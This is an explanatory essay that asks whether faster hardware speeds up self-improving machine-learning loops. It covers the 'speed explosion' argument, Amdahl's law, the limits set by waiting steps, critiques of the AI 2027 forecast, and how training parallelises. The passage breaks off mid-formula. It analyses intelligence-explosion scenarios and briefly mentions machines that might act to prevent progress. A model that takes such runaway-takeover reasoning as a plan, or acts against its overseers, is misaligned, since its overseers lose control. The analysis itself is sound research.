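# Does Doubling Compute Double the Speed of Self-Improving Machine Learning?

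## Faster computers and the argument for an ever-faster loop

In machine learning, a program gets its behaviour from data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Developers improve such a program by proposing a change, training the changed system, testing it against the old one, and keeping the change if it helps. They then start again from the better system. If the better system helps with the next repetition, for example by writing code or labelling data, the process is an improvement loop. A round is one full pass through the loop, from a proposed change to a tested result that the next pass builds on.

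Improvement loops run on computing hardware, which has grown exponentially more powerful for decades. There is a roughly forty-year-old argument that such a loop must speed up at least as fast as its hardware, until its improvement becomes runaway. Whether that is right depends on what takes up the time in each round of improvement.

Suppose an engineer wants an email service's spam filter to use the age of a sender's address. The numbers in this example are made up but ordinary. Training the new version on last year's mail takes six hours, and checking it against old messages with known labels takes ten minutes. Old messages are a poor guide to what spammers will try next, so the engineer gives the new filter to one user in a hundred and waits a week to see how much mail those users mark as junk by hand. If the amount falls, the new filter replaces the old one and begins labeling the mail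 used to train the next version, which completes the loop.

Training and checking are compute-bound steps, meaning they take less time on faster hardware. The week with real users is a waiting step, because its length depends on something outside the computer (here people, but it could be machines or materials). A computer twice as fast would finish the training in three hours, but users would not read their mail any sooner. Thinking of the change is also a waiting step when a person does it, but it becomes compute-bound if a program takes over. Automation can therefore turn waiting steps into compute-bound ones, and the argument for a runaway loop starts by assuming that it has done this for every step.

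### What grows, and how fast

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors (tiny switches) on a chip doubles about every two years. The long-run record fits it well. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, according to the Global Priorities Institute's summary of *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad. That is almost exactly 25 doublings in 50 years.

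Moore's law describes the number of transistors on a chip, not the chip's speed. When Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, compared Moore's law with the past performance of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips on which most machine learning runs), its researchers therefore had to assume that operations per second double along with the transistors. Several other quantities are also called "compute growth", and they differ a great deal.

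| What grows | Growth per year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on the best chips, 1972–2022 | about 41% | 2 years | Global Priorities Institute |
| Raw operations per second of one GPU | about 20% | about 3.8 years | Epoch AI |
| Operations per second of one AI chip, on 16-bit numbers | 36% | 2.3 years | Epoch AI |
| Performance per dollar spent on AI chips, since 2023 | about 49% | 1.7 years | Epoch AI |
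| Computing power of the largest AI data centre, since August 2024 | about 3.3 times | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Total AI computing capacity, since 2022 | about 3.3 times | 7 months | Epoch AI |

The raw speed of a GPU has grown slowly. Chip makers got further gains by adding circuits for machine-learning arithmetic and by letting programs use shorter, less precise numbers. The totals at the bottom of the table grow far faster, mainly because companies are spending more to buy more chips, and Moore's law has little to do with it. If one chip improves by 36 per cent a year while the total grows 3.3 times a year, the number of chips has to grow roughly 2.4 times a year.

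Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use the figure of 3.3 times a year from work by Josh You and colleagues at Epoch. That now looks somewhat high for the present. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that newly added capacity had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. In a November *Data Insights* entry, Epoch AI reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year.

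Those newer figures are more comparable to the older one than they look, although they describe additions at least in part and the older one sounds like a measure of the whole stock. Epoch's researchers got the 3.3 by fitting a trend to quarterly sales, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. And a stock that consists almost entirely of recent purchases must soon grow at about the same rate as the purchases. In 2025, by another Epoch AI estimate, the stock tripled while new installations grew 2.7 times, as one would expect when sales growth is easing and the stock's growth has not yet slowed to match.

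### The speed explosion

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would design a better one still, which would do the same in turn. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". A separate argument, about speed, doesn't require the designers to become more intelligent. The philosopher David Chalmers calls it the "speed explosion" in *The Singularity* (2010). He credits it to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who set it out in *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* (1985), and quotes a short version published in 1996 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became well known for writing about the risks of AI.

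It goes like this. Computer speed has been doubling every two years with human beings doing the design work. Now let programs as capable as those human designers take over, and let them run on the chips they design. Their first doubling takes two years, as before. After it they think twice as fast, so they get through the next two years' worth of work in one year by the calendar. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and so on:

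2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

The first *n* doublings take 4 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) years. After ten doublings, the designers are about a thousand times faster and a day and a half of the four years remains. The infinitely many remaining doublings fit into that day and a half. The total time is always twice the length of the first doubling.

Yudkowsky later put the same reasoning into a differential equation, in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008). Write *t* for calendar time, *y* for the working time that the designers have lived through, and *s* for the speed of their computers. With human designers, and in convenient units, Moore's law reads *s* = eᵗ. If the designers' work is what really drives progress, the law should read *s* = eʸ. And if the designers run on the computers, their working time piles up at the rate *s*, so that

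dy/dt = eʸ, with the solution y = −ln(C − t),

which goes to infinity at the finite date *C*. With a two-year doubling this version arrives after about 2.9 years and not four, only because the designers here benefit from each small improvement at once, where in the simple sum they wait for a whole doubling.

Chalmers adds a variant in which each generation of machines is also ten per cent more intelligent than the last. Infinitely many generations then fit into four years, and speed and intelligence both pass every finite level. He accepts that the laws of physics rule out a literal infinity, but argues that human thought is probably nowhere near the physical limits, so a process that stopped only at those limits would still go very far in a short time. Yudkowsky makes much the same point about the ultimate limits on computation. The obvious objection that nothing real becomes infinite therefore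 does not defeat the argument, which has to be judged on its premises.

### What has to be true for the sum to work

The argument first requires machines that can do the designers' whole job. Chalmers thought in 2010 that software, not hardware, was the biggest obstacle to such machines, and that extrapolating hardware trends was a poor guide to when they would arrive. They are less remote now. Cunningham and colleagues report signs over the past year of AI systems speeding up AI research, though this is still well short of doing the whole job.

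The sum also assumes that progress in chips depends on the designers' working time rather than calendar time. The historical record cannot settle this because human designers have always thought at the same speed, so a calendar year has always contained the same amount of thinking, and a curve that fits one measure fits the other. Yudkowsky prefers working time because research improves chips and the mere passage of time does not. That seems right, but "work" has to include experimenting and building as well as thinking, as he says himself.

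Another premise is that every doubling takes two years of work, however many came before. If there are diminishing returns, later doublings take more work, and the terms of the sum shrink more slowly or not at all. Yudkowsky conceded in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* (1998) that nothing justified extending the doubling time without end, or giving the machines exactly the abilities and doubling time of human researchers. He wrote that he had meant "Recursive Moore's Law" as an introduction to explosive growth and positive feedback. He did not consider it a plausible scenario, partly because it left out increases in intelligence.

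The differences in the table start to matter at the step from better chips to faster designers. The sum gives an explosion in 4.6 years with the 2.3-year doubling of a single chip's performance, and in fourteen months with the seven-month doubling of total capacity. Using the seven-month doubling would be a mistake, because buying more chips provides more designers working side by side, and makes one designer think faster only if the program that does the thinking can spread itself over the extra chips. Chalmers notes that Solomonoff treated a growing population of artificial researchers as a separate effect. Yudkowsky similarly argues that ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years. His 2008 version avoids the problem by assuming that the designers are simulated human brains, which do many things in parallel, and that their computers do not yet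 exploit all of that parallelism.

The argument depends most on the premise that is easiest to overlook, which is that every part of the work speeds up with the chips. The second doubling takes one year instead of two only if everything that took two years now takes one, and design is just part of that. Somebody also has to build the factory, run the wafers through it, test the chips and sell enough of them to pay for the next factory. The short versions from 1996 leave all of this out. In 2008 Yudkowsky spelled out that robotics has to keep to the same curve and supply the designers with fast hands and senses, and that the customers and investors have to run on the chips too. In effect, he assumes that the entire economy speeds up with its computers.

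The economist Robin Hanson had objected almost at once to Yudkowsky's short version of the argument. In a message to a futurist mailing list, *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* (Hanson, 1996), he said that computer power is not the same thing as smartness and asked for a more detailed argument for the claimed doubling. A reply posted that evening under the same heading answered the first objection by saying that the machines in the argument already match human researchers, so speed alone is enough from there. That is a fair answer to what Hanson wrote, but it assumes that nothing else research needs will ever run short.

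History gives some reason to doubt that. In *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, a discussion of the writer Vernor Vinge's ideas hosted on Hanson's website, one participant observes that the rate of progress rose greatly over the hundred thousand years before the last century, though the processors involved, by which he means human brains, got no faster. So progress can accelerate without faster thinking. Faster thinking might still accelerate progress, but the two are evidently not linked as closely as the sum requires.

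### Intel's engineers

One reply is that the loop already exists in Moore's law, since chip engineers work with computers that keep improving. Yudkowsky spent much of *Sustained Strong Recursion* explaining why he found this unconvincing, although he was himself arguing that a runaway was possible.

He first proposes judging the strength of a feedback loop by whether adding to the accumulated stock changes the rate of growth. For example, a man who earns $100,000 a year might buy one bond and spend the $500 it pays him annually. The bond raises his income only once, and a $10,000 windfall would barely change his future earnings. If he always invested half of whatever he had, the same windfall would keep raising his earnings year after year.

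Suppose that in 2008 engineers at the chip maker Intel could use only computers of the kind available in 1998. Or suppose that they received computers from 2018, sealed so that nobody could learn anything from how they were built. Yudkowsky thought that "not all that much happens" in either case. He took eighteen months as the normal wait for the next generation of chips, and guessed that it would be nineteen months with the older computers and seventeen with the newer ones.

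Computing power that doubles every eighteen months grows about a hundredfold in ten years. His guess therefore implies that making the engineers' computers a hundred times better or worse would change the pace of chip development by five or six per cent. He reasoned that computing power was not what held the engineers back, and supposed that Intel spent far more on salaries and fabrication plants than on computers for its designers. He added that he didn't work at Intel and was open to correction.

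A commenter called GenericThinker tried to correct Yudkowsky. He wrote that modern chips have so many transistors that engineers can only design them by computer, and that they must simulate a design to find its errors before manufacturing. Simulating an advanced chip would be impossible on 1998 hardware, he argued, and better simulation had also made it possible to shrink transistors each time. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many old machines together and could easily afford to do so, but he conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a real problem. Another commenter thought the actual bottleneck was getting the smaller circuits to work reliably.

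GenericThinker's objection has some force, but mostly against the half of the experiment that takes computers away. Too little computing power can stop a project, but the old argument requires extra power to keep producing extra speed, and having far more than enough may barely help. Neither man had figures from inside a chip company, so "seventeen months" is best read as an informed layman's estimate. The experiment's structure is more useful than the number, because anyone can ask how much sooner a machine learning team would finish its next round if it had a hundred times as many computers and everything else stayed fixed.

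Yudkowsky then changes the scenario so that the engineers and the rest of the economy run on the computers, with fast robots to do physical work. If this civilisation received chips from six doublings ahead, without the knowledge of how to make them, its growth rate in calendar time would rise 64-fold. With computers running at 64 times the old speed, even a stall in chip progress that lasted ten years for the researchers would last only about eight weeks for an outside observer.

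The gap between six per cent and a factor of 64 arises because faster chips speed up different shares of the work in the two cases. For the human engineers they speed up little besides the simulations, while for the simulated civilisation they are assumed to speed up everything. Yudkowsky also mentions an intermediate case, in which hands and senses are the scarce resource. He writes that the equation should then use the growth in their speed instead of the growth in computing speed. That makes the pace of the loop depend on the robots, so doubling chip speed no longer doubles it. He spends only a few lines on this case, although it describes most real work better than either of his extremes.

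Hanson's reply beneath the essay questioned the word "recursion". If it means accelerating growth, he wrote, nobody has yet shown that sped-up people researching how to speed up would count. If it means a loop of factors that each encourage the next, many such loops never accelerate. He also complained that the model was extremely stark and omitted items found in even the simplest standard models of economic growth. Yudkowsky conceded that most AI systems would not take off, and that a process that feeds on its own output can sit in a bottleneck for a billion years if that output is flat or bounded. He maintained that a strong loop transforms the growth curve. His example of a weak one was Douglas Engelbart, a pioneer of interactive computing who "wasn't running on his own chips" and whose inventions helped his later work, but never enough to yield a steady stream of further inventions.

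Hanson had the stronger argument about definitions, and economists have since built his distinction into their own. Cunningham and colleagues define a feedback loop as outputs that return as inputs, and note that almost any technology has one. They reserve the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. They show that a feedback loop does not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, because research can run into diminishing returns or a bottleneck can hold back the loop.

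### Obstacles and limits

Chalmers treated the objections most systematically, although he was thinking mainly about intelligence and less about speed. He sorts what could prevent an explosion into three classes. Structural obstacles are failures of the mechanism. Humans may already be near the upper limit of intelligence, or may be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or each gain may lead to a smaller one, such as 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5. Correlation obstacles arise if improving the self-improving ability, such as programming, doesn't improve the abilities people care about. Manifestation obstacles leave the ability intact but stop anyone from using it. They may be circumstances, such as disasters or shortages of energy or money, or motives, because people or the machines themselves might not want to continue or might actively prevent it.

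Chalmers judged diminishing returns the most serious structural obstacle and motives the most likely cause of failure overall. He has no separate category for waiting. The closest is a shortage of resources, which he says stops most feedback loops in nature, though he concludes that energy will probably suffice for many generations of machines.

The omission does little to weaken his own thesis. He asks whether machines far beyond human level will follow "soon after" the first ones that surpass people, and allows "soon after" to mean decades. A loop that spends most of each round waiting could still produce them in that time. The four-year sum leaves no room for such delays, because it is only a claim about timing.

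Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, took up Chalmers's paper in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). He separates speed from intelligence more sharply than Chalmers does, considers what bounds intelligence might have, and asks what an explosion would look like to participants and to observers. If a simulated society and its simulated surroundings speed up by the same factor, its members notice no change in their own lives, but the world outside the simulation appears to them to slow down.

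If a society running 64 times faster still needed a week of answers from ordinary email users, it would wait more than a year for them by its own clock. After the next doubling, it would wait more than two. The terms in the earlier sum (two years, one year, six months) halve each time only because no step in them waits for the outside world. If one step takes as long after every doubling as it did before, the terms can't keep halving.

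## How the slowest step limits the speed of the whole loop

Simple arithmetic gives the cost of a step that never gets shorter. Let *C* be the number of days that the compute-bound steps of a round take on today's hardware, and *W* the number of days that the waiting steps take. If new hardware does the computing *s* times as fast, the length of a round is

T = C/s + W.

Faster hardware shrinks the first term and leaves the second alone. The speed of a loop is the number of rounds it completes in a given time, or 1/T, so the new speed divided by today's is

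(C + W) / (C/s + W).

However large *s* becomes, *T* stays above *W*, so the loop can never run more than (*C* + *W*)/*W* times as fast as it does today. For the spam filter, which takes six hours and ten minutes of computing and a week with real users, that limit is about 1.04, so even an infinitely fast computer would speed up the engineer's loop by less than four per cent.

That result is expected because the round consists almost entirely of waiting, but loops with much less waiting also have low ceilings. Suppose the company replaces its filter with a far larger model, which takes eight days to train and check, and shortens the trial with users to two days. Waiting now takes up two of the round's ten days, so the ceiling is 10/2 = 5.

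| Hardware speed-up | Computing (days) | Waiting (days) | Length of round (days) | Speed of loop | Waiting share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 1.67 | 33% |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 8 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3.33 | 67% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 0.008 | 2 | 2.008 | 4.98 | 99.6% |

The first doubling of hardware speed shortens the round by four days, but the fourth shortens it by only half a day. In every row, the speed of the loop is five times the waiting share, because both are inversely proportional to the length of the round. A team that knows only its present waiting share, *w*, can therefore work out that faster hardware will speed up its loop by at most a factor of 1/*w*. If waiting takes up half of each round, even unlimited computing power can at most double the loop's speed.

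The table also shows when it becomes worth shortening the wait instead. At the start, doubling the hardware speed makes the loop 67 per cent faster, while halving the wait to one day makes it 11 per cent faster. Once the hardware is 16 times as fast, halving the wait makes the loop 67 per cent faster, and doubling the hardware speed again makes it only 11 per cent faster. The company could sensibly ignore its two-day trial for years before it became the main limit on the loop's speed.

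The *s* in the formula is the speed-up that training and checking actually get. Doubling the number of chips does not necessarily halve the time a training run takes.

### Amdahl's law

Computer designers know this limit as Amdahl's law, the rule that speeding up part of a process cannot make the whole take less time than the remaining parts. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, made the argument in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, a short paper against the idea that the future lay in connecting many processors. He observed that about 40 per cent of the instructions executed in production work went on managing data, a share that had barely changed in ten years. This work seemed to be sequential, so extra processors wouldn't speed it up. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve the share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third.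 He concluded that this overhead alone limited a parallel machine to five to seven times the speed of a sequential one.

The lower figure follows from the same sum as the example. Half of 40 per cent is 20 per cent, and a process with a fifth of its time beyond the reach of the improvement can run at most five times as fast. Amdahl's paper contains no equations, as the editors of a 2007 reprint remark. The usual formula appears in Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, which was written to dispute how people applied it. With *w* for the waiting share at the start, it reads

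speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s),

which is the earlier expression with top and bottom divided by C + W.

A step spent waiting, such as a two-day trial with users, is a harder limit than the one Amdahl had in mind. His sequential part was computation, so a faster single processor would shorten it, and he recommended building faster single processors for that reason. Faster or additional processors don't shorten the trial.

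The law applies to organisations too. In June 2026 the AI developer Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, most of it written by the company's Claude models. Anthropic warns that counting lines of code overstates the gain in productivity. People still had to review the code, and that review became a new bottleneck. Staff also came up with far more ideas and projects than the company could pursue.

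Code review is a waiting step that software can partly take over. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. Other waits are harder to shorten. Anthropic's examples are waiting decades to learn a drug's long-term effects and waiting until the constitution allows an election. The ceiling (C + W)/W is permanent only if *W* consists of waits of this second kind. Amdahl left room for progress on his bottlenecks, writing that engineers had overcome one obstacle after another in sequential computers, though it was always hard to foresee how.

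### What the ceiling rules out

Anyone who predicts that a loop will run *f* times as fast is also claiming that waiting takes up less than 1/*f* of its time at the start. In a ten-day round, waiting could take at most 9.6 hours for a speed-up of 25, 58 minutes for 250, and about seven minutes for 2,000.

*AI 2027*, a widely discussed forecast from 2025, assumes that AI systems will multiply the pace of AI research by 25, then 250, and eventually 2,000, fitting what it estimates as more than a century of unaided work into a few years. A critical post, *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, objects that such speed-ups require practically every detail of the research process to get faster. The post lists activities that a simple model leaves out, such as collecting and cleaning data, designing evaluations and checking for safety. It adds that in practice Amdahl's law often starts to limit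 gains at speed-ups as small as twofold.

The forecast anticipates this objection. It argues that progress could more than double even if carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI does nothing to speed it up, provided that AI chooses much better experiments. The forecast is right that Amdahl's law limits how often rounds finish, not how much each one achieves. But a loop with two days of waiting in a ten-day round can run at most five times as fast, so to progress 2,000 times as fast, each round would need to achieve at least 400 times as much. The critical post replies that research consists of many different activities, and that good choices in one will not make up for every bottleneck in the others.

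A commenter on the post objected that mathematics would surely advance more than a thousand times as fast if the thousand best mathematicians were each copied a billion times and run at a thousand times human speed. It probably would, because pure mathematics has almost no waiting steps once the mathematicians run on computers. *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, the follow-up post, concedes that the original misread parts of the forecast, especially how much it expects of a "superhuman AI researcher". Such a system has to do a researcher's whole job, including the parts that would otherwise have been bottlenecks. The follow-up still describes the highest factors as hard to believe, but allows that this might be a failure of intuition.

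The concession was reasonable, but it applies to steps that a program can take over, which then move from *W* to *C*. A step that waits for users to open their mail stays in *W* however capable the researcher is, so the argument about 2,000-fold speed-ups depends on how many such steps AI research contains.

### How much of hardware growth reaches the loop

Hardware improves gradually, so it is useful to know how fast the loop is speeding up at any given moment. Suppose the hardware's speed is growing at a rate *g* per year. The computing time C/s is then shrinking at the rate *g*, which takes g × C/s days per year off the round. As a fraction of the whole round, that is

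g × (C/s)/T.

The second factor is the share of the round that is compute-bound at that moment, 1 − w. The loop's speed therefore grows at the rate g(1 − w), where g is the growth rate of the hardware's speed.

In the example, hardware doubles in speed every two years, and computation initially takes up 80 per cent of each round. At that initial rate, the loop would double in speed in 2/0.8 = 2.5 years. But as the hardware gets faster, waiting takes up a larger share of the round and the loop's growth slows. The doubling time implied by the current rate rises to four years when waiting takes up half the round, and to ten years when it takes up 80 per cent. The loop therefore takes 2.8 years to double in speed the first time and another 5.2 years to double again. It cannot double a third time, because that would require eight times its original speed, and the waiting time limits it to less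 than five times.

Economists would call the compute-bound share an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input. At the start, hardware that is one per cent faster makes the loop 0.8 per cent faster. After four hardware doublings, the same improvement makes it only 0.2 per cent faster. The elasticity falls even though hardware keeps improving on schedule, because each doubling reduces the share of the loop's time that depends on compute. This decline is a reason for caution about any elasticity measured in a single year. Cunningham and colleagues warn that falling elasticities can turn an acceleration into a temporary spurt.

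The effect becomes obvious only late, as the number of completed rounds shows. In the eight years that the hardware takes to become 16 times as fast, the loop completes 730 rounds. It would have completed 292 with no hardware growth, and about 1,580 if the whole ten days had shrunk with the hardware. The team therefore gets a little under half the rounds it might have hoped for, a shortfall it could easily mistake for ordinary inefficiency. In the following eight years, the hardware becomes another 16 times as fast, but the loop completes only about 1,350 rounds, while a loop without waiting would complete about 25,300.

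Faster hardware growth would bring the loop close to its ceiling sooner without changing the ceiling. If the computing became twice as fast every seven months, waiting would take up 80 per cent of the round after 28 months instead of after eight years.

### The speed explosion with a wait in it

In the speed explosion, each round doubles the speed of the hardware that carries out the next one. The rounds then take C + W days, C/2 + W, C/4 + W, and so on, and *n* of them take

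2C(1 − 1/2ⁿ) + nW, or about 2C + nW.

If the first round takes eight days of computing and two of waiting, and only the computing time halves each round, the first five rounds last 10, 6, 4, 3 and 2.5 days. (No real hardware doubles in speed every few days, but the pattern is the same on any timescale.) Ten rounds take 36 days, 16 of computing and 20 of waiting, and a hundred rounds take 216 days. Without the wait, infinitely many rounds would fit into 16 days. The wait adds two days to every round, so the total time grows without limit and the pace approaches one round every two days.

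The finite end point therefore disappears, however short the wait, but the process can still be fast. Suppose a tenth of the original two-year doubling, or about ten weeks, is spent on a step that never speeds up. Ten doublings then take about 5.6 years, compared with just under four in the original calculation. The chips still end up a thousand times as fast, and they continue to double in speed every ten weeks.

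A longer wait slows the loop more. If building and equipping a factory takes one of the two years and cannot be sped up, ten doublings take about 12 years, and no doubling takes less than a year. Such waits are most likely in physical work. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on how AI might progress from human-level to far superhuman ability, argues that steps requiring physical manipulation, such as making better chips, cannot speed up without limit and will dampen self-improvement.

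An obstacle that multiplies the length of each round has a very different effect from one that adds a fixed time to it. Forethought, a research organisation that studies rapid AI progress, considers a multiplying obstacle in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). The paper expects AI systems to find it harder to produce good training data once they have surpassed the human experts they learn from, but argues that the handicap will be about the same at every stage. Each step might take 50 per cent longer than it otherwise would and still be shorter than the step before. In the speed explosion, that changes the terms to 3 years, 1.5, 0.75 and so on, so the end point still exists but comes after six years instead of four.

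By contrast, an extra two days in every round would remove the end point, even though they would at first lengthen the round by much less than 50 per cent. Forethought's conclusion therefore holds for data that AI systems can compute themselves, but it would fail if every round needed new data that took people a set number of weeks to collect in the outside world.

Some steps that seem to take a fixed amount of time can be shortened. Training a new model from scratch takes months, and critics have suggested that this alone would prevent runaway progress in AI software. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, splits the loop into two steps, improving the software and retraining. Its median estimate is that the efficiency of AI software must double about five times before the first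 step takes half as long. Halving the retraining time requires a sixth doubling, which developers use to train an equally capable model with half the computation, provided they can spread the training over enough chips. Both steps then take half as long, so progress still accelerates.

This works because retraining is compute-bound. If the second step were three months of user trials, no number of software doublings would halve it. Even a step that can shrink causes delay if it starts out long. In a separate spreadsheet model, Forethought assumes that the first training run takes 100 days. Under one middling set of assumptions, the software takes about 16 months to reach the model's infinite end point, compared with five months without retraining. If the first run takes 30 days, the software gets there in ten months.

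Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a result much like the corrected sum by a different route. Here research carries on continuously, but an improvement speeds up further research only after a delay τ, which covers everything needed to get it into a working successor. Write *v* for the pace of research, σ for how quickly further progress gets harder, and *g* for how strongly an improvement raises the productivity of later research (this *g* has nothing to do with hardware growth). A small lead over the expected path then grows at a rate λ that satisfies

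λ + vσ = v g e^(−λτ).

Dividing by *v* and letting it grow without limit removes the first term and leaves σ = g e^(−λτ), so

λ = ln(R)/τ, where R = g/σ.

The lead is multiplied by *R* once per delay, and extra research cannot make it grow faster. If *R* is 2 and the delay is half a year, the lead can grow at most fourfold in a year. The hardware in the corrected sum likewise ends up doubling once per wait. Burtsev uses half a year as a plausible delay and has no measurements of *R*, so the result gives the form of the limit but not its present value. The delay also includes training, which faster hardware would shorten. But the delay still sets a limit, even though research in this model never stops to wait for results.

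### When the work in a round grows

The round-length formula is based on four assumptions: the steps of a round follow one another, each round begins when the last has ended, *C* and *W* stay the same, and every round brings an equal gain. Real teams depart from all four. They can replace some of the waiting with a stand-in test, such as a simulator, or try to get a larger gain from each round.

They can also let *C* grow. This was Gustafson's objection to the way people used Amdahl's law. At Sandia National Laboratories, he and his colleagues had run three physics simulations on a machine with 1,024 processors. Between 0.4 and 0.8 per cent of the work was sequential, for which Amdahl's formula allows speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200, but they reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021. Gustafson explains that people use a larger machine to run a larger problem, with a finer grid or more time steps,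 in about the same time as before. Hardly anybody buys one to run the same problem faster. Only the parallel part of the work therefore grows with the machine.

Machine learning teams can do the same. With hardware 16 times as fast, the company could keep its ten-day round and do 16 times as much computing in the eight days not spent waiting. Waiting would still take up 20 per cent of the round, so the processors would be idle no longer than before, but the loop would run no faster. Gustafson was right that a large machine need not go to waste, but he measured the work done, and in an improvement loop more work helps only if it leads to a better system. The round-length formula cannot show whether a model trained with 16 times the computation would be enough of an improvement to make up for the rounds forgone.

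### Overlapping rounds

The assumption that each round starts only after the last one ends is the easiest to drop. While users try out one version of the filter, the computers are idle and could be training another. Forethought also assumes in its note on retraining that software improvement and training happen in sequence, but only for simplicity, and points out that developers can keep improving the software while the next model trains.

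How much extra compute helps depends on whether the next version needs the result of the last test. Suppose one candidate uses the sender's address, another looks at the links in a message, and a third handles attachments. Each is worth testing whatever happens to the others, so the company can start training the next one as soon as the computers are free. Each result still arrives C/s + W days after its training began, but a new result arrives every C/s days.

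| Hardware speed-up | Results in 30 days if each needs the last | Results in 30 days if candidates are independent | Average number of trials under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 5 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 15 | 1 |
| 8 | 10 | 30 | 2 |
| 16 | 12 | 60 | 4 |

The third column doubles with every doubling of the hardware, without limit. Overlap makes little difference when waiting is a small part of the round, but with the fastest hardware in the table it produces five times as many results. For the number of tests on independent candidates, the old argument that progress keeps pace with hardware can therefore still hold, however long the wait.

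However, faster hardware only speeds up the loop if the company can run more trials at once. The number of trials under way is the length of a trial times the rate at which new ones start, or Ws/C, so it doubles when the hardware speed doubles. If each trial needs one user in a hundred and nobody can use two filters at once, the company has room for 100 trials. It reaches that number when its hardware is 400 times as fast as at the start. After that, it gets at most 50 results a day unless it finds more users or needs fewer per trial. The wait has then become a limit on capacity, which the company can sometimes raise by spending money.

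Getting many results is also different from completing many rounds. If ten changes all help and don't interfere with one another, the company can keep all ten, and testing them side by side is as good as testing them in turn. If the ten are alternative ways of doing the same thing, the company keeps only the best one and takes one step forward. The best of ten is likely to be better than the first one tried, but usually not ten times better.

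Overlapping steps helps little in a chain, where each version builds on the results of the last test. Spare computers can prepare the next step but cannot finish it, so the fivefold limit on speedup still holds. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a theoretical paper on how much effort AI-assisted work still requires, claims that truly new ideas in AI research form such a chain. It argues that more copies of an AI system would not help produce them, but a system that thinks 100 times as fast as a human researcher could produce a year's worth in a few days. This is more an assumption about how ideas arise than a finding, and it applies only to thinking. In the example, a year of ten-day rounds run on hardware 100 times as fast would still take about 76 days, including 73 days of trials with users.

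A team with spare computing power can try to get ahead of the chain by preparing for every possible test result. If the company will either keep the new version or go back to the old one, the team can train a successor for each case and discard one when the result arrives. Staying two tests ahead takes four successors, and staying three ahead takes eight. Each doubling of computing power lets the team work at most one more test ahead, so exponential growth in hardware gives roughly linear growth in the speed of the chain. The successors also need trials, so the number of users required doubles with every step ahead.

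Guessing works only when the possible results are few enough to list. If the next version will learn from the messages that users mark as junk during the trial, there are too many possible results to prepare for, and the company's computers have to wait until those messages come in.

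## What more computing power does to training runs and experiments

Hardware that performs each operation faster shortens the computing in a round. But most growth in computing power comes from adding chips, which shortens a calculation only if it can be split into parts that run at the same time.

A team with twice the computing power can run twice as many experiments at once, double the size of each run, or try to finish the same run in half the time. Of these, only the last can shorten a round of self-improvement.

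### Serial speed and throughput

Throughput is the total number of operations a machine does per second, including those it does in parallel. Serial speed is how fast it completes a chain of operations in which each depends on the result of the previous one. Until the early 2000s, new processors improved both. Smaller transistors allowed a faster clock, which sets the pace of a processor's steps, so old programs ran faster on new chips without code changes.

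Clock rates have risen little since 2004. The fastest desktop processors have gone from just under four billion cycles a second to about six billion, less than one doubling in two decades. Asterisk's *How Hardware Affects AI Progress*, a magazine article from the time of GPT-4, describes the rates as flat. According to the article, the cause is that manufacturers cannot make the gate, the part of a transistor that switches the current, any narrower. Engineers more often blame heat. Manufacturers could no longer lower the voltage as they shrank the transistors, so a much faster clock would have made chips too hot to cool.

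The number of transistors kept growing, and designers used the extra ones to build more processing units that work in parallel. GPUs take this furthest, with thousands of small units doing the same arithmetic on different numbers. The 36 per cent annual growth in the speed of AI chips is therefore almost entirely growth in throughput.

A chip also has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them. By Asterisk's figures, the rate at which memory delivers data grew 30-fold in twenty years, while operations per second grew 90,000-fold. Asterisk estimated that a six-month training run on the hardware of the time would spend about two and a half months moving data. If only the arithmetic became twice as fast, the run would still take more than four months. Programmers can reduce the transfers, and one method of doing so tripled the training speed of GPT-2, but according to the article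 such savings are one-time gains.

### How far one training run can spread

A large training run consists of many thousands of updates. In each update, the chips take a batch of examples, work out how a small change in each of the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) would affect its errors, and adjust all the parameters slightly to reduce those errors. The next update starts from the adjusted parameters, so it cannot begin until the current one has finished.

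The work inside one update can be split across chips. In the usual method, each chip holds a copy of the model, processes its share of the batch, and averages its result with those of the others. To give twice as many chips a full load, the team doubles the batch. That shortens the run only if larger batches reduce the number of updates needed. At first they do, because a few examples give only a rough estimate of the best direction in which to adjust the model, and averaging over more examples allows larger, more reliable steps. Once the average is close to the best direction, more examples improve it little, so enlarging the batch further saves few updates.

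A common approximation for the number of updates needed to reach a given quality is

N = M × (1 + K/B),

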